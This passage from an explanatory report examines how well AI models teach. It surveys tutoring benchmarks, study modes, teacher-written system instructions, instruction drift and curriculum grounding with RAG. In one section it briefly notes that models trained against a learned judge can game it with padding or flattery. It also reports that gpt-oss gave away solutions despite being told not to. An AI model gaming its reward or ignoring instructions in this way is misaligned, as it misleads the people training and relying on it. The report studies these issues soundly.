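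Scale AI's *TutorBench* hints at which knowledge is missing. According to Scale Labs, the models it tested met 53.4 per cent of the criteria for analytical work such as identifying right and wrong steps, but only 37.4 per cent of those for offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies. Examples and analogies are the core of what Shulman called pedagogical content knowledge. The scores are low partly because Scale AI kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50 per cent. The best overall score has risen from an initial 55.65, by GPT-5, to 68.55, by Muse Spark.

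General ability helps to some extent. In TutorMoments, the larger model in a family usually beat the smaller one. But GPT-5.5 did worse than the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro on every score, with both prompts, which would be very hard to explain if teaching skill simply followed from general ability.

### Exam knowledge that stays unused

Perhaps models know how to teach but fail to act on that knowledge. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) measured the knowledge with multiple-choice questions from exams that help determine teachers' careers in Chile. One question asks how a preschool teacher could tell that children can communicate the properties of natural objects. The correct answer is the child who rubs some seeds and says "Prickly". A child who silently collects leaves in a basket is exploring nature but hasn't communicated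 any of its properties.

Lelièvre and colleagues tested 97 models on 899 general questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 89 per cent, and the smallest version of Llama 3.2 scored 28 per cent, little better than guessing among four options. They estimate that teachers would score about 50 per cent.

That estimate is rough. The researchers did not have results for individual questions, so they gave each question the average mark of its exam paper. They also dropped about a tenth of the questions, which most models had answered wrongly and which proved flawed on inspection. If Gemini had got all of those wrong, it would still have scored about 80 per cent, so the finding that the best models know more of this material than the average candidate probably holds.

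Yet in TutorMoments, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 22 per cent for appropriate rigour with the plain prompt, against 71 per cent with the explicit one. The same model produced both scores, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Some of the rise may come from the prompt's description of what the scoring rewards, but the model had to understand that description to follow it.

An exam also tests only part of a tutor's work, because each question describes the situation, makes clear that a decision is needed and lists four options. A tutor has to notice during a conversation that a student's correct answer is a chance to ask why, and then has to think of the question.

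Pedagogical knowledge may still be connected to how well a model teaches. Gemini, the top scorer on the exam, was also the least bad of the seven models in TutorMoments at challenging students, with a plain-prompt rigour score of 22 per cent. The other six were released after the 2025 exam results, so the two sets of scores cannot show whether exam marks predict tutoring. Lelièvre and colleagues expected some relation, since human teachers with more pedagogical knowledge tend to teach better, but they did not test for one. Their results also give reason for caution. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, a Google model tuned for teaching, scored 77 per cent and the general-purpose GPT-4o scored 78, so the exam did not detect whatever the tuning changed.

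### Information about the learner that doesn't change the reply

Good judgement also requires a tutor to use what it learns about the student. Older tutoring software does this with rules, such as giving a particular hint after a wrong step in an equation. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) asked whether language models respond to the same information.

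Borchers and Shou took 75 situations from sessions in which ten children solved equations with tutoring software while a parent helped. For each situation, they gave a model the equation, the child's correct steps and errors, the hints shown so far, the software's suggested next step and the skills involved. The model then proposed messages for the parent to send. They repeated this five times, leaving out one piece of information each time. They tested two sizes of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which produced 1,350 responses in total.

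The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) that is similar for responses with similar meanings. They then compared the responses each model gave with and without a piece of information. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information produced a statistically significant change. The larger Llama's responses shifted when it was not given the child's errors.

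Borchers and Shou conclude that the models hardly adapt, but their test could easily have missed adaptation. They counted a change only if the two responses to the same situation differed more than randomly shuffled responses, most of which came from different situations. Suppose that removing the student's errors from the prompt changes a model's advice from "check the sign in your second step" to "what would you do next?". That change would matter to the child, but both messages concern the same equation, so they may still be more similar to each other than to advice about another one. A better baseline would be the difference between two responses to an identical prompt. The one positive result is also weak evidence, because 15 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive more than half the time.

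The examples are more persuasive than the statistics. When a child was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, the small Llama suggested asking what the child thought should come next, which would suit almost any equation. GPT-4o referred to cancelling the constant before dividing. Yet an automatic classifier of teaching quality rated the small Llama highest of the three overall, so a generic question can score well on a scale that doesn't measure whether it fits the child.

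Newer models also neglect information about the student. Six CSTutorBench questions included a student's earlier attempts, such as changing a loop from 10 repeats to 100 because the robot kept stopping. The 11 models earned between 8 and 67 per cent of the marks for building on those attempts.

Other results show that models can infer what a learner is missing. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a learner moves through a network of points and collects rewards, knowing only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one link. The best choice depends on what the learner probably doesn't know. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the learner doesn't know a link worth 5 extra points, revealing it is worth 4 points on average. If there is a 20 per cent chance that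 the learner doesn't know a link worth 12, revealing it is worth only 2.4, although a teacher who considered only the rewards would choose it.

Most models made choices much like those of an ideal teacher who infers the learner's gaps from their route. They relied on simple rules less than human players did. In a second experiment, the researchers first asked the models to mark three links that the learner might not know. The models marked sensible links, but their later teaching did not reliably improve, although the same exercise had helped people. The models were already close to the best possible score, so they had little room to improve. The game is also much simpler than a lesson, because the learner is perfectly rational and there is no conversation to interpret.

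The feedback and tutoring studies described earlier are further evidence that models take the learner into account. A label such as "English language learner" changed what models wrote about the same essay. Models seem to respond readily to a short description of a student but less reliably to the details of the student's work, which are harder to interpret and more useful for teaching.

Tutoring systems are often given too little information about the learner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring systems and found that only 20 explicitly estimated what the learner knew. Fourteen of those used the estimate to choose what to do next.

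### No cheap check for good teaching

In mathematics and programming, developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing them with the correct answer or by running the code. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. *What Broke & Why* contrasts this with training against a learned judge, which a model can satisfy with padding or flattery. Teaching has no equivalent check, because its result is what a student can later do alone, which may only show weeks after the conversation.

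Developers therefore have to choose between imperfect signals. According to Adak and colleagues, scores for single replies are plentiful and easy to learn from, but a model can learn to score well without teaching better. Students' later results reflect learning more closely, but they are noisy, and it is hard to say which of twenty replies produced them. General-purpose models are also unreliable judges of tutoring replies. When Petukhova and Kochmar asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the better of two, the models agreed with people between 58 and 66 per cent of the time.

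If this explanation is right, teaching should lag behind skills with checkable answers as models advance. The case of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern, but the rising TutorBench scores show that teaching improves too. This evidence doesn't isolate the cause, because developers rarely publish how much of their training went into each skill.

Macina and colleagues provide the best evidence against it, since they built a check that a program can run. Their simulated student attempts a problem 16 times before tutoring and 16 times afterwards, and the reward is based on the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

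gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student that solves 4 of 16 attempts before tutoring and 10 of 16 afterwards improves from 0.25 to 0.625. This is half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. Training used this reward and also required the tutor to say nothing false and not to give away the solution. The largest model trained this way reached the level of Claude Opus 4.8 on TutorMoments. There is therefore a usable training target, at least for short mathematics problems.

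But a language model has to judge both conditions, so the check is not fully automatic. Training also made the tutors gradually withdraw support and assign independent work less often, though both are good teaching practice. Their benefit appears over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one, so the check could not measure it.

### Vague requests and divided teachers

Much of the variation may come from unclear requests and instructions rather than poor judgement. Someone who types "Is x = 2?" could be a student practising for an exam, a parent checking homework or an engineer in a hurry. A full solution is a reasonable reply to the parent or the engineer, but not to the student. Even an instruction to use everything one knows about great tutoring doesn't specify how long a student should struggle, so different models, or the same model on different runs, may offer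 help at different points.

Experienced teachers also settle this differently. In TutorMoments, they disagreed about roughly a third of the moments that more than one of them had judged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of this disagreement is noise, because teachers may have had different points in the same stretch of dialogue in mind. Petukhova and Kochmar give an example that is harder to dismiss as noise. A tutor had asked for 6 times 9 + 2 and the student answered 99. A reply reminding the student to multiply before adding got the maximum score on their weighted rubric, while "Great try! What was your first step?" lost over a quarter of the points, mostly because it did not locate the mistake. The people comparing the two preferred the question. A sensible teacher could choose either, because the reminder corrects the error sooner but the question lets the teacher find out how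 the student thinks.

Disagreement of this kind limits how consistent we can expect a tutor to be, but it doesn't justify over-scaffolding at most moments, as GPT-5.5 did with the plain prompt. Vagueness also can't explain why gpt-oss gave away solutions after an explicit instruction not to, or why seven models with the same detailed prompt ranged from 40 to 83 per cent in how often they pushed for rigour appropriately at relevant moments.

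Vague requests and training that rewards direct help are also compatible explanations, because training determines how the model fills the gaps a vague request leaves. Together they have the strongest support, since many models lean towards helping by default and a clear request changes this considerably. Unused knowledge of teaching seems to be part of the same problem, because the request that makes a model hold back help also gets it to use that knowledge. There is good evidence that subject skill and teaching skill don't always go together, but it comes from comparisons between models that differ in many other ways. The lack of an easy check on teaching is plausible mainly as a reason why developers have not trained the habit away. The claim that models ignore information about the learner is the weakest, at least in its simple form, because they do use it but sometimes give a label more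 weight than the student's work.

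## How far can instructions alone make a model teach well?

If models give too much help partly because nobody has specified what kind to give, a better system instruction should make their teaching more consistent. Writing one is probably the most common way to adapt a model, and it is the easiest, since a teacher can do it in ten minutes and change it after a bad lesson.

A language model keeps no memory between replies, so each time a student writes, the software sends it the system instruction, the conversation so far and the new message as one text. The model then continues that text. Developers train assistants to follow system instructions, so an instruction not to reveal answers makes the model less likely to reveal them. But nothing in the model prevents it from doing so, and gpt-oss still gave solutions away in Lane and Kageler's tests.

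### What a short instruction leaves open

A teacher might write this for students working on equations such as 3x + 5 = 20:

> You are a mathematics tutor for 12-year-olds. Ask for the student's own attempt before you help. Never state the final answer. Keep every reply under 60 words. Give a hint when the student is stuck. Challenge the student when they are ready.

A simple program could count the words in each reply and search for "x = 5", but it could not check whether the student was stuck or ready, because that requires judgement.

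Even the ban on giving answers is ambiguous. Suppose a student asks whether x is 2, then 3, then 4, then 5. A tutor that truthfully replies yes or no lets the student find the answer without doing any algebra. A tutor that says to subtract 5 and then divide 15 by 3 also obeys the rule, but it leaves the student only the arithmetic. A stricter reading would stop the tutor from confirming a correct answer, which would frustrate a student who has solved the equation and wants to check the result.

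"Stuck" is even harder to interpret. A student who gives up after ten seconds and one who has struggled for ten minutes may both type "I don't get it", and the model receives the same words unless the software also provides the time. "Ready" is unclear too, because one correct answer could be a lucky guess, but waiting for five would bore a student who understood the method immediately. The instruction also leaves open what to do when its parts conflict, for example when a misconception about what 3x means takes 100 words to correct.

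The teacher could replace these judgements with thresholds, such as giving a hint after two failed attempts, but that would treat a slip and a deep misunderstanding alike. The teacher could also describe the judgements in more detail. Zhang and colleagues' explicit prompt did this, with large gains, but the models still had to determine when a student was ready.

### The companies' study modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that guides students with questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), ChatGPT's version runs on system instructions that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and education specialists. The instructions tell the model to encourage active participation, present a manageable amount of information at a time, prompt the student to reflect and give useful feedback. The mode gives hints and quizzes, and tries to match the student's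 level by asking questions and using what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats.

OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly as students responded. It accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", and planned to train the teaching behaviour into its main models later. A model can also follow such instructions and still teach badly. When the education writer Furze asked for help with the word "synecdoche" in *First Impressions of ChatGPT’s Study Mode*, ChatGPT asked a series of questions and then gave a quiz, without waiting for an answer. Questions and quizzes are both on OpenAI's list of features, but a good tutor would have asked one question and waited for the reply. This was a single test of the first version, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

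At launch, students could turn study mode on and off during a conversation, and parents had no way to lock it on, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. OpenAI has since made the mode harder for teenagers to ignore. In August 2026 it began moving users it believes to be under 18 into a separate version, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). When a student seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, ChatGPT can show a reminder and point them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in study mode, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), but this default does not lock the mode on. OpenAI's announcement does not mention whether the company has carried out its plan to train study mode's behaviour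 into its models.

Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, appeared in Gemini in August 2025. In November 2026, Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing it to Google Classroom, its software for organising schoolwork, and to Search. The Classroom version is for schools that have already enabled Gemini, and the Search version started as a pilot in selected American schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Google says the mode asks step-by-step questions instead of giving final answers.

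Google's mode may depend less on instructions than OpenAI's does. The Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch, in *Googleの汎用AI「Gemini」が教育現場で活躍* (2026), attributes Gemini's personalised tutoring to LearnLM, which Google trained to follow teaching instructions.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that students could leave Google's Guided Learning mode too, switching back to ordinary Gemini at any time. It also found that the tool would complete homework and essays, and that the line between helping and doing the work was often unclear. Google plans to switch off Gemini and Search for school pupils' accounts until an administrator turns them on. Rojas reports that this change is due in early 2027. It will let schools decide whether pupils get these products at all, but would not by itself keep a pupil in Guided Learning.

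Anthropic's Claude already had a Learning Mode when OpenAI launched study mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* describes Claude's mode as similar, with guiding questions, follow-up questions and prompts to reflect.

A student who has understood the method and wants to check an answer can have a good reason to switch off the teaching instructions. But the students most likely to do so are presumably those who want to avoid the work, and even good instructions have no effect once they are off. Direct answers are also easy to get. When Common Sense Media gave 180 homework assignments to AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, it answered every one in full.

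### When teachers write the instructions

Teachers know their pupils and course better than OpenAI does, so they might write better instructions. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 27 American middle-school teachers, most of them science teachers, who attended workshops in the summer of 2026 on a tool for building classroom chatbots. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build and test a chatbot.

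The teachers described the chatbot's purpose and rules in their own words and could also give it a character and tone. The tool placed this text before the conversation each time the model replied. The teachers could choose among six models, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 down to the very small Llama 3.2 3B.

Most teachers used the rules to describe how to teach. Twenty-four included a teaching strategy in them, such as step-by-step guidance, and 14 set limits, such as not giving direct answers or discussing other topics. One teacher wanted a tutor that would become a coach as students gained experience, giving more prompts and fewer direct answers.

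To check whether the chatbots behaved as intended, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade about 290 exchanges from the teachers' tests. It scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 4 on four criteria. The researchers then combined the scores for each chatbot and counted 3 or 4 as a pass.

| Criterion | What a passing reply does | Chatbots that passed, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Addresses the main request in the message | 24 |
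| Persona | Shows most of the requested character and tone | 22 |
| Rules | Follows most of the teacher's rules | 19 |
| Purpose | Serves most parts of the stated purpose | 16 |

The chatbots were better at answering the message and sounding right than at doing the job the teacher had built them for. The scale probably explains part of the low score for purpose. A teacher might build a chatbot to help students plan an experiment, which takes many exchanges. A first reply that asks what the student wants to find out would be good tutoring, but it could be scored as a failure because it serves only a small part of that purpose. Riahi and colleagues suggest that a broad goal is harder to detect in a single reply. The result for rules is easier to interpret. About three in ten chatbots did not follow most of the rules their teachers had set.

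Teachers' own tests had similar results. A chatbot about the water cycle answered a question on its topic and declined one outside it, as its author wanted. Two teachers who had asked for open-ended, step-by-step reasoning did not get it. Another teacher told two models not to give the answer, and one gave it anyway. Teachers therefore can't assume that an instruction they tested on one model will still work when the school or the company switches to another.

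Some of the failures may have come from the teachers' wording. Several found the settings hard to interpret, and one said a length limit had forced them to be more specific. The teachers had only an hour to learn the tool, so practice might raise the scores. But the messages came from teachers trying out their own chatbots, and students who want an answer would probably press harder.

The judge's scores exactly matched the researchers' 83 per cent of the time, but the researchers had already revised the scoring prompts using the same 58 exchanges, so agreement on new exchanges could be lower. The study also did not test unconfigured chatbots, so it cannot show how much difference the instructions made. Responsiveness, for example, would presumably have been high without them.

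### Does more detail help?

If short instructions leave too much open, longer ones might do better. Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* on a related task, writing assessment questions. The models wrote questions on 17 topics in machine learning and data science at each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of thinking from remembering a fact to creating something new.

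The researchers used five prompts. One contained no educational details, and the other four specified graduate students in India and gave increasingly detailed guidance. Five large models had already written 2,550 questions for an earlier study, and eight small models that can run on a school's own computers wrote another 4,080.

One check was whether each question used a verb that suits its level, such as "define" for remembering or "design" for creating. Experts had also rated the large models' questions. The table shows the published results as percentages, averaged across models. The last column gives the share of good questions that the experts judged to test the intended level.

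| Prompt | Suitable verb, large models | Suitable verb, small models | Good questions at the intended level, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sparsest) | 67 | 83 | 65 |
| 2 | 86 | 89 | 75 |
| 3 | 84 | 87 | 61 |
| 4 | 94 | 88 | 73 |
| 5 (most detailed) | 96 | 89 | 50 |

The large models depended much more than the small ones on how detailed the prompt was. They chose a suitable verb less often than the small models with the sparsest prompt, but more often with the most detailed one. Jaldi and colleagues argue that the small models' steadiness makes them attractive to schools, where teachers often write short prompts.

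Size may have little to do with it, however. The large models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model, while the small ones were much newer and included Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Developers may have become better at training models to fill in what a short prompt leaves out. Researchers would have to compare large and small models of the same generation to separate the effects of size and age.

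The experts' ratings matter more for teaching. Between the second prompt and the fifth, the share of questions with a suitable verb rose by 10 percentage points, while the share of good questions at the intended level fell by 25. "Evaluate the usual definition of overfitting" uses a verb near the top of Bloom's ranking, but a student could answer it from memory. More detailed prompts seem to have made the models better at choosing suitable verbs without making the questions more demanding. The fourth prompt did almost as well as the second, so something particular to the fifth may have caused the decline. Either way, longer instructions are not always better, and a check on wording can miss a drop in quality.

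### Instructions that fade

A tutor also has to keep following its instructions as the conversation grows. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested this with language level, which a program can estimate after every message. They instructed models to tutor in Spanish for a beginner (A1), intermediate (B1) or advanced (C1) learner on the Common European Framework of Reference, a six-level scale for language learners. In the instruction, they named the level, described what learners at that level can do, and told the model to keep its grammar and vocabulary within it.

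Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each held 30 nine-turn conversations per level, for a total of 360. In each conversation, the same model played both tutor and student, with a separate history for each role. The student always began by saying "Hola".

The instruction worked at first, and tutors wrote the easiest Spanish for beginners and the hardest for advanced learners. On one readability scale, where a higher score means easier text, messages for intermediate learners averaged 4 to 9 points below those for beginners, and messages for advanced learners averaged 12 to 17 points below. But the text became harder as the conversations continued, and the three levels moved closer together. Messages for beginners also grew longer. Even the messages for advanced learners averaged about 70, which is suitable for Spanish schoolchildren, so these learners may never have got advanced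 Spanish.

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call the convergence "alignment drift" and conclude that instructions alone may be too fragile for long conversations. But the tutor may instead have been adapting to its student. The model playing the student was told to be a student learning Spanish, but not at which level, and if a supposed beginner writes fluent Spanish, it is sensible for a tutor to gradually raise its level. The researchers acknowledge that the student could have influenced the tutor, but expect that using human students would make little difference, because other research has found that models lose track of instructions with real users. Simulated students kept strictly at A1 would provide a better test. The experiment also used small models that newer ones have replaced.

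*Drift No More?* (2025), a later study outside education, suggests that a model drifts only so far from its instructions as a conversation lengthens, contrary to the common assumption that it keeps drifting. In rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, the study compared models' behaviour at each turn with that of a reference model that keeps to the goal. The difference levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it.

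A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each turn adds 2 units of drift, while the instruction, which the model still receives every turn, removes a fifth of the drift that has built up. Drift then settles at 10 units, where the instruction removes as much as each turn adds. If regular reminders double the fraction removed to two fifths, drift settles at 5 units.

This suggests that tutoring software should repeat the important parts of its instructions every few turns, which takes almost no effort. But even if a tutor stops getting worse, it may still perform poorly, for example by giving away one answer in three. Repeating a vague instruction, such as "challenge the student when ready", also doesn't make it more precise.

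### Where instructions are enough

Instructions work best when software can check the result and reject a bad reply. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan needed such a check even for their simplest rule, which was to keep everything in Spanish. Gemma and Llama sometimes added English translations for beginners, and Qwen occasionally switched to Chinese. Their program detected these sentences and had the model rewrite the reply. A tutoring product can enforce limits on length, language and the exact wording of an answer in the same way. An enforceable rule may still be unwise, since a beginner might have found the translations helpful.

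Software cannot check in this way whether the tutor let a student struggle for long enough. A good instruction can still improve such judgements, so it is the sensible first step for anyone adapting a model. How much it helps depends on the model and the wording, and teachers can only find out by testing. They should try an instruction over a whole conversation, with the awkward messages students really send, and test it again whenever the model changes.

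## Does tying a model to a curriculum or course make its teaching fit better?

Even carefully tested instructions to a model rarely include what a class covered last week, which words its textbook uses or which method its teacher expects. A general-purpose model fills these gaps with what it learned in pre-training. Grounding gives it the course material to use instead.

Tying a model to a curriculum or course might make its replies more accurate, fit them better to the curriculum and the learner's level, or improve its teaching moves. These are separate improvements, and most studies of grounding measure only accuracy or fit.

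### From textbook to reply

A developer can put a short document, such as a one-page lesson plan, straight into the prompt. For a textbook or a whole course, the usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG:

1. Software splits the material into passages, such as pages or paragraphs.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning.
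3. When a student asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar lists.
4. The software adds those passages to the prompt, next to the question and the system instruction.
5. The instruction tells the model to base its answer on the passages, and often to cite them.

The usual measure of similarity in the third step is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

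cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

As a simplified example with two-number embeddings, suppose a question has the embedding (3, 4) and two passages have (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three have length 5, so the first passage scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the second scores (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The software therefore selects the first passage.

Suppose a first-year secondary pupil in Malaysia asks how to work out −3 + 5. The national teaching plan expects pupils to add integers on a number line, according to *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (Wahid, Nadim and colleagues, 2025). Without grounding, a model might tell the pupil to subtract 3 from 5 because the signs differ, then keep the sign of the larger number. This gives the correct answer, 2, but the class may never have seen the method. With grounding,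 the software could find a number-line example in the teacher's notes, and the model could tell the pupil to start at −3 and move five steps to the right.

The second reply is no more accurate than the first, but it fits the course better. Both replies leave the pupil equally little to do. A tutor would probably teach better by asking "Where on the line would you start?", but including the right page in the prompt doesn't make a model respond with a question like that.

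### What a curriculum map adds

Similarity search finds passages that resemble the question, which may not be the ones the student needs. A pupil who starts at 3 instead of −3 needs to review placing negative numbers on the number line, which is a separate objective in the Malaysian plan. A curriculum map links each topic or standard (an official statement of what students should learn) to the ones it leads to. Software can follow a link backwards and retrieve material on the earlier topic.

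The largest public effort of this kind is Knowledge Graph, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025), a philanthropic organisation, published in September 2025. It contains the standards of all 50 US states in English, mathematics, science and social studies. According to Learning Commons, the project that provides Knowledge Graph, software can use it to look up the state's exact wording of a standard, what comes before and after that standard and, in mathematics, the smaller skills that make it up. Teachers can now use Knowledge Graph through ChatGPT for K-12 Teachers and Claude for Teachers, according to Learning Commons' *News & Updates*.

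Material can match a state's standards without fitting a class. Learning Commons gives the example of a correct fractions worksheet that doesn't use the diagram, vocabulary or order of ideas from an earlier lesson. A teacher who uses that curriculum would notice the mismatch at once. The map therefore also needs to describe particular curricula, lesson by lesson.

The links in such a map are suggestions more than rules. Learning Commons' *Generating prerequisite practice questions* warns that students do not always need to master an earlier standard to be ready for a later one. Software that treated the links as strict requirements could send a capable student back to work they don't need, which is a form of over-scaffolding.

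Maps also differ in how they are made. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) takes its topics from the documents that education boards publish, because textbooks bring in vocabulary that the curriculum doesn't require. It contrasts this approach with K12-KGraph, which uses a language model to extract topics and links from official Chinese textbooks. Software then checks that no chain of prerequisites loops back on itself, and people verify the result. In *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026), researchers had GPT-4 propose links between the topics of 26 lessons and discarded every link it labeled ambiguous or two-way. This method takes little effort, and a teacher can check the result, but a link that GPT-4 labels as clearly one-way can still be wrong. The researchers left the most useful step, tracing an individual student's difficulty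 back to its likely cause, for future work.

### Does the model stick to its sources?

Studies of accuracy usually measure how closely answers match a reference text. In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested models on 477 questions, each based on one page of a 628-page undergraduate mathematics textbook. They scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.475 without the textbook and between 0.514 and 0.552 with retrieved pages. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model run on the researchers' own hardware, improved more, from 0.276 to 0.384.

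These scores may overstate the gain in correctness. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers from the same textbook pages, so a reply that reused the book's wording would score higher even if it was no more correct. Chen and colleagues call word overlap a weak measure for mathematics.

Newer models also benefit. In *Comparative Analysis of Direct Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for PL/SQL Educational Support*, Iordache, Tudor and Oprea (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro as assistants for a database programming course. Access to Oracle's official documentation raised all three models' faithfulness, which is roughly the share of claims in an answer that the source text supports. With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 0.69, so roughly three in ten of its claims lacked support in the documentation. Many of those claims may still have been true, since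 these models learned a lot about programming in pre-training, but a student couldn't have checked them against the source. An answer can also be faithful but wrong if it repeats a textbook's mistake.

Faithfulness was also the main weakness of DeepTutor, an open-source system that combines course material with a memory of each student's earlier sessions. In *DeepTutor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 270 tasks based on university textbooks and research papers. Gemini 3 Flash powered both the tutors and the simulated students, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations and the practice questions that followed. The table compares DeepTutor with a simple tutor that used the same model and retrieval tool.

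| Score, from 1 to 5 | Simple tutor | DeepTutor |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source | 3.22 | 3.36 |
| Personalisation | 4.24 | 4.59 |
| Guidance the student can act on | 4.44 | 4.56 |
| Vividness | 3.89 | 4.81 |
| Logical depth | 3.99 | 4.61 |
| Practice questions anchored in the source | 2.46 | 2.96 |

DeepTutor's writing stage is meant to cite every claim it takes from a source, but its faithfulness score was barely higher than the simple tutor's and varied more between disciplines than any other score. Over all ten scores, DeepTutor averaged 3.91 and the simple tutor 3.53, a difference of 10.8 per cent. Grounding can't explain this difference, because both tutors could search the same material. Vividness, which measures how engaging the presentation is, contributed the most, about a quarter of the difference.

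Zhao, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of grounding by removing one part of DeepTutor at a time. When they removed the course material, the score for anchoring practice questions in the source fell most, followed by faithfulness. Removing the memory of the student mainly hurt personalisation and how well the practice questions matched the student's weaknesses. So a textbook mostly changes the content of the tutoring, and fitting it to a particular student takes information about that student. The students were simulated and a model judged the results, but human raters preferred DeepTutor to the simple tutor on broadly the same qualities in a comparison of 45 sessions.

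### Fit to a national curriculum

Wahid and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of curriculum fit. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions in Malay on rational numbers, 100 with each of four methods. In two methods, the prompts specified only the school year and topic. In the other two, they also included passages retrieved from 84 pages of teachers' notes.

The researchers compared the embedding of each question with those of the objectives in the official teaching plan and kept the highest similarity score. These scores averaged 0.86 and 0.89 for the grounded methods, and 0.58 and 0.55 for the others. They also gave each question to a separate system that could search only the teaching plan, and counted the question as valid if the system found relevant text and produced a plausible answer. By this test, 92 and 96 per cent of the questions were valid with grounding, and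 15 and 12 per cent without it.

The gap is very large, but both checks score questions higher when they resemble the plan's wording, and no teacher rated the questions. The ungrounded prompts were also very sparse. The teaching plan is a single page, so the researchers could have pasted it into the prompt and compared the results to see whether retrieval adds anything. The ungrounded questions were fluent and broadly correct but too generic for the course, which makes it clear that the model's Malay was not the problem.

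Models may need less help fitting their teaching to a pupil's age than to where the pupil lives. According to PulseAugur's *LLMs struggle to align with state history curricula, study finds*, a short summary of a research paper, models adapt well to American pupils' grade level in history, but their choice of topics can follow a state's perceived politics instead of its actual curriculum. If that is right, naming the state in a prompt is a poor substitute for supplying its curriculum.

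One national example is Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which publishes free teaching materials in England. Oak's government record, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, lists the underlying general-purpose model as GPT-4o. Aila retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection and can also base a plan on one particular lesson, which Oak calls content anchoring. Subject specialists wrote and reviewed these lessons to match the national curriculum, and Oak expects the lessons to make Aila's plans more accurate and reduce Americanisms.

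A randomised trial tested Aila with 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 over ten weeks in autumn 2025. Teachers told to use it spent 76 per cent as long preparing lessons as those told to avoid it, about 2.5 hours a week against 3.3, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources no worse than the other group's.

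The trial doesn't show whether grounding made the plans better, because it didn't compare Aila with an ungrounded version of the same model. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools or none. "No worse" is also a weak result for a tool designed to fit more closely. An earlier trial, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, found that teachers who used ordinary ChatGPT spent 69 per cent as long on planning as colleagues who used no AI. The time savings in the two trials aren't comparable because the comparison groups followed different rules, but the earlier trial shows that a general-purpose model saves time too.

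Even the time saving is puzzling, because teachers in the Aila group used Aila for only about 7 per cent of their lessons in an average week. Aila could have directly saved a quarter of all preparation time only if those lessons would otherwise have taken at least that much. This is possible, because Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which presumably takes longest. But teachers recorded their own hours and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may come from how they reported their time.

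Fit can also depend on things that no curriculum document contains. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a lesson-planning system for poorly resourced schools in India. In interviews, one mathematics teacher valued a geometry plan that used household objects and local buildings as examples. Teachers also used the plans to satisfy officials who required written lesson plans, so they weren't judging the plans on teaching quality alone. The interviews didn't compare these plans with plans made without the curriculum material, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from that material.

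### A tutor trained on a Hindi dictionary

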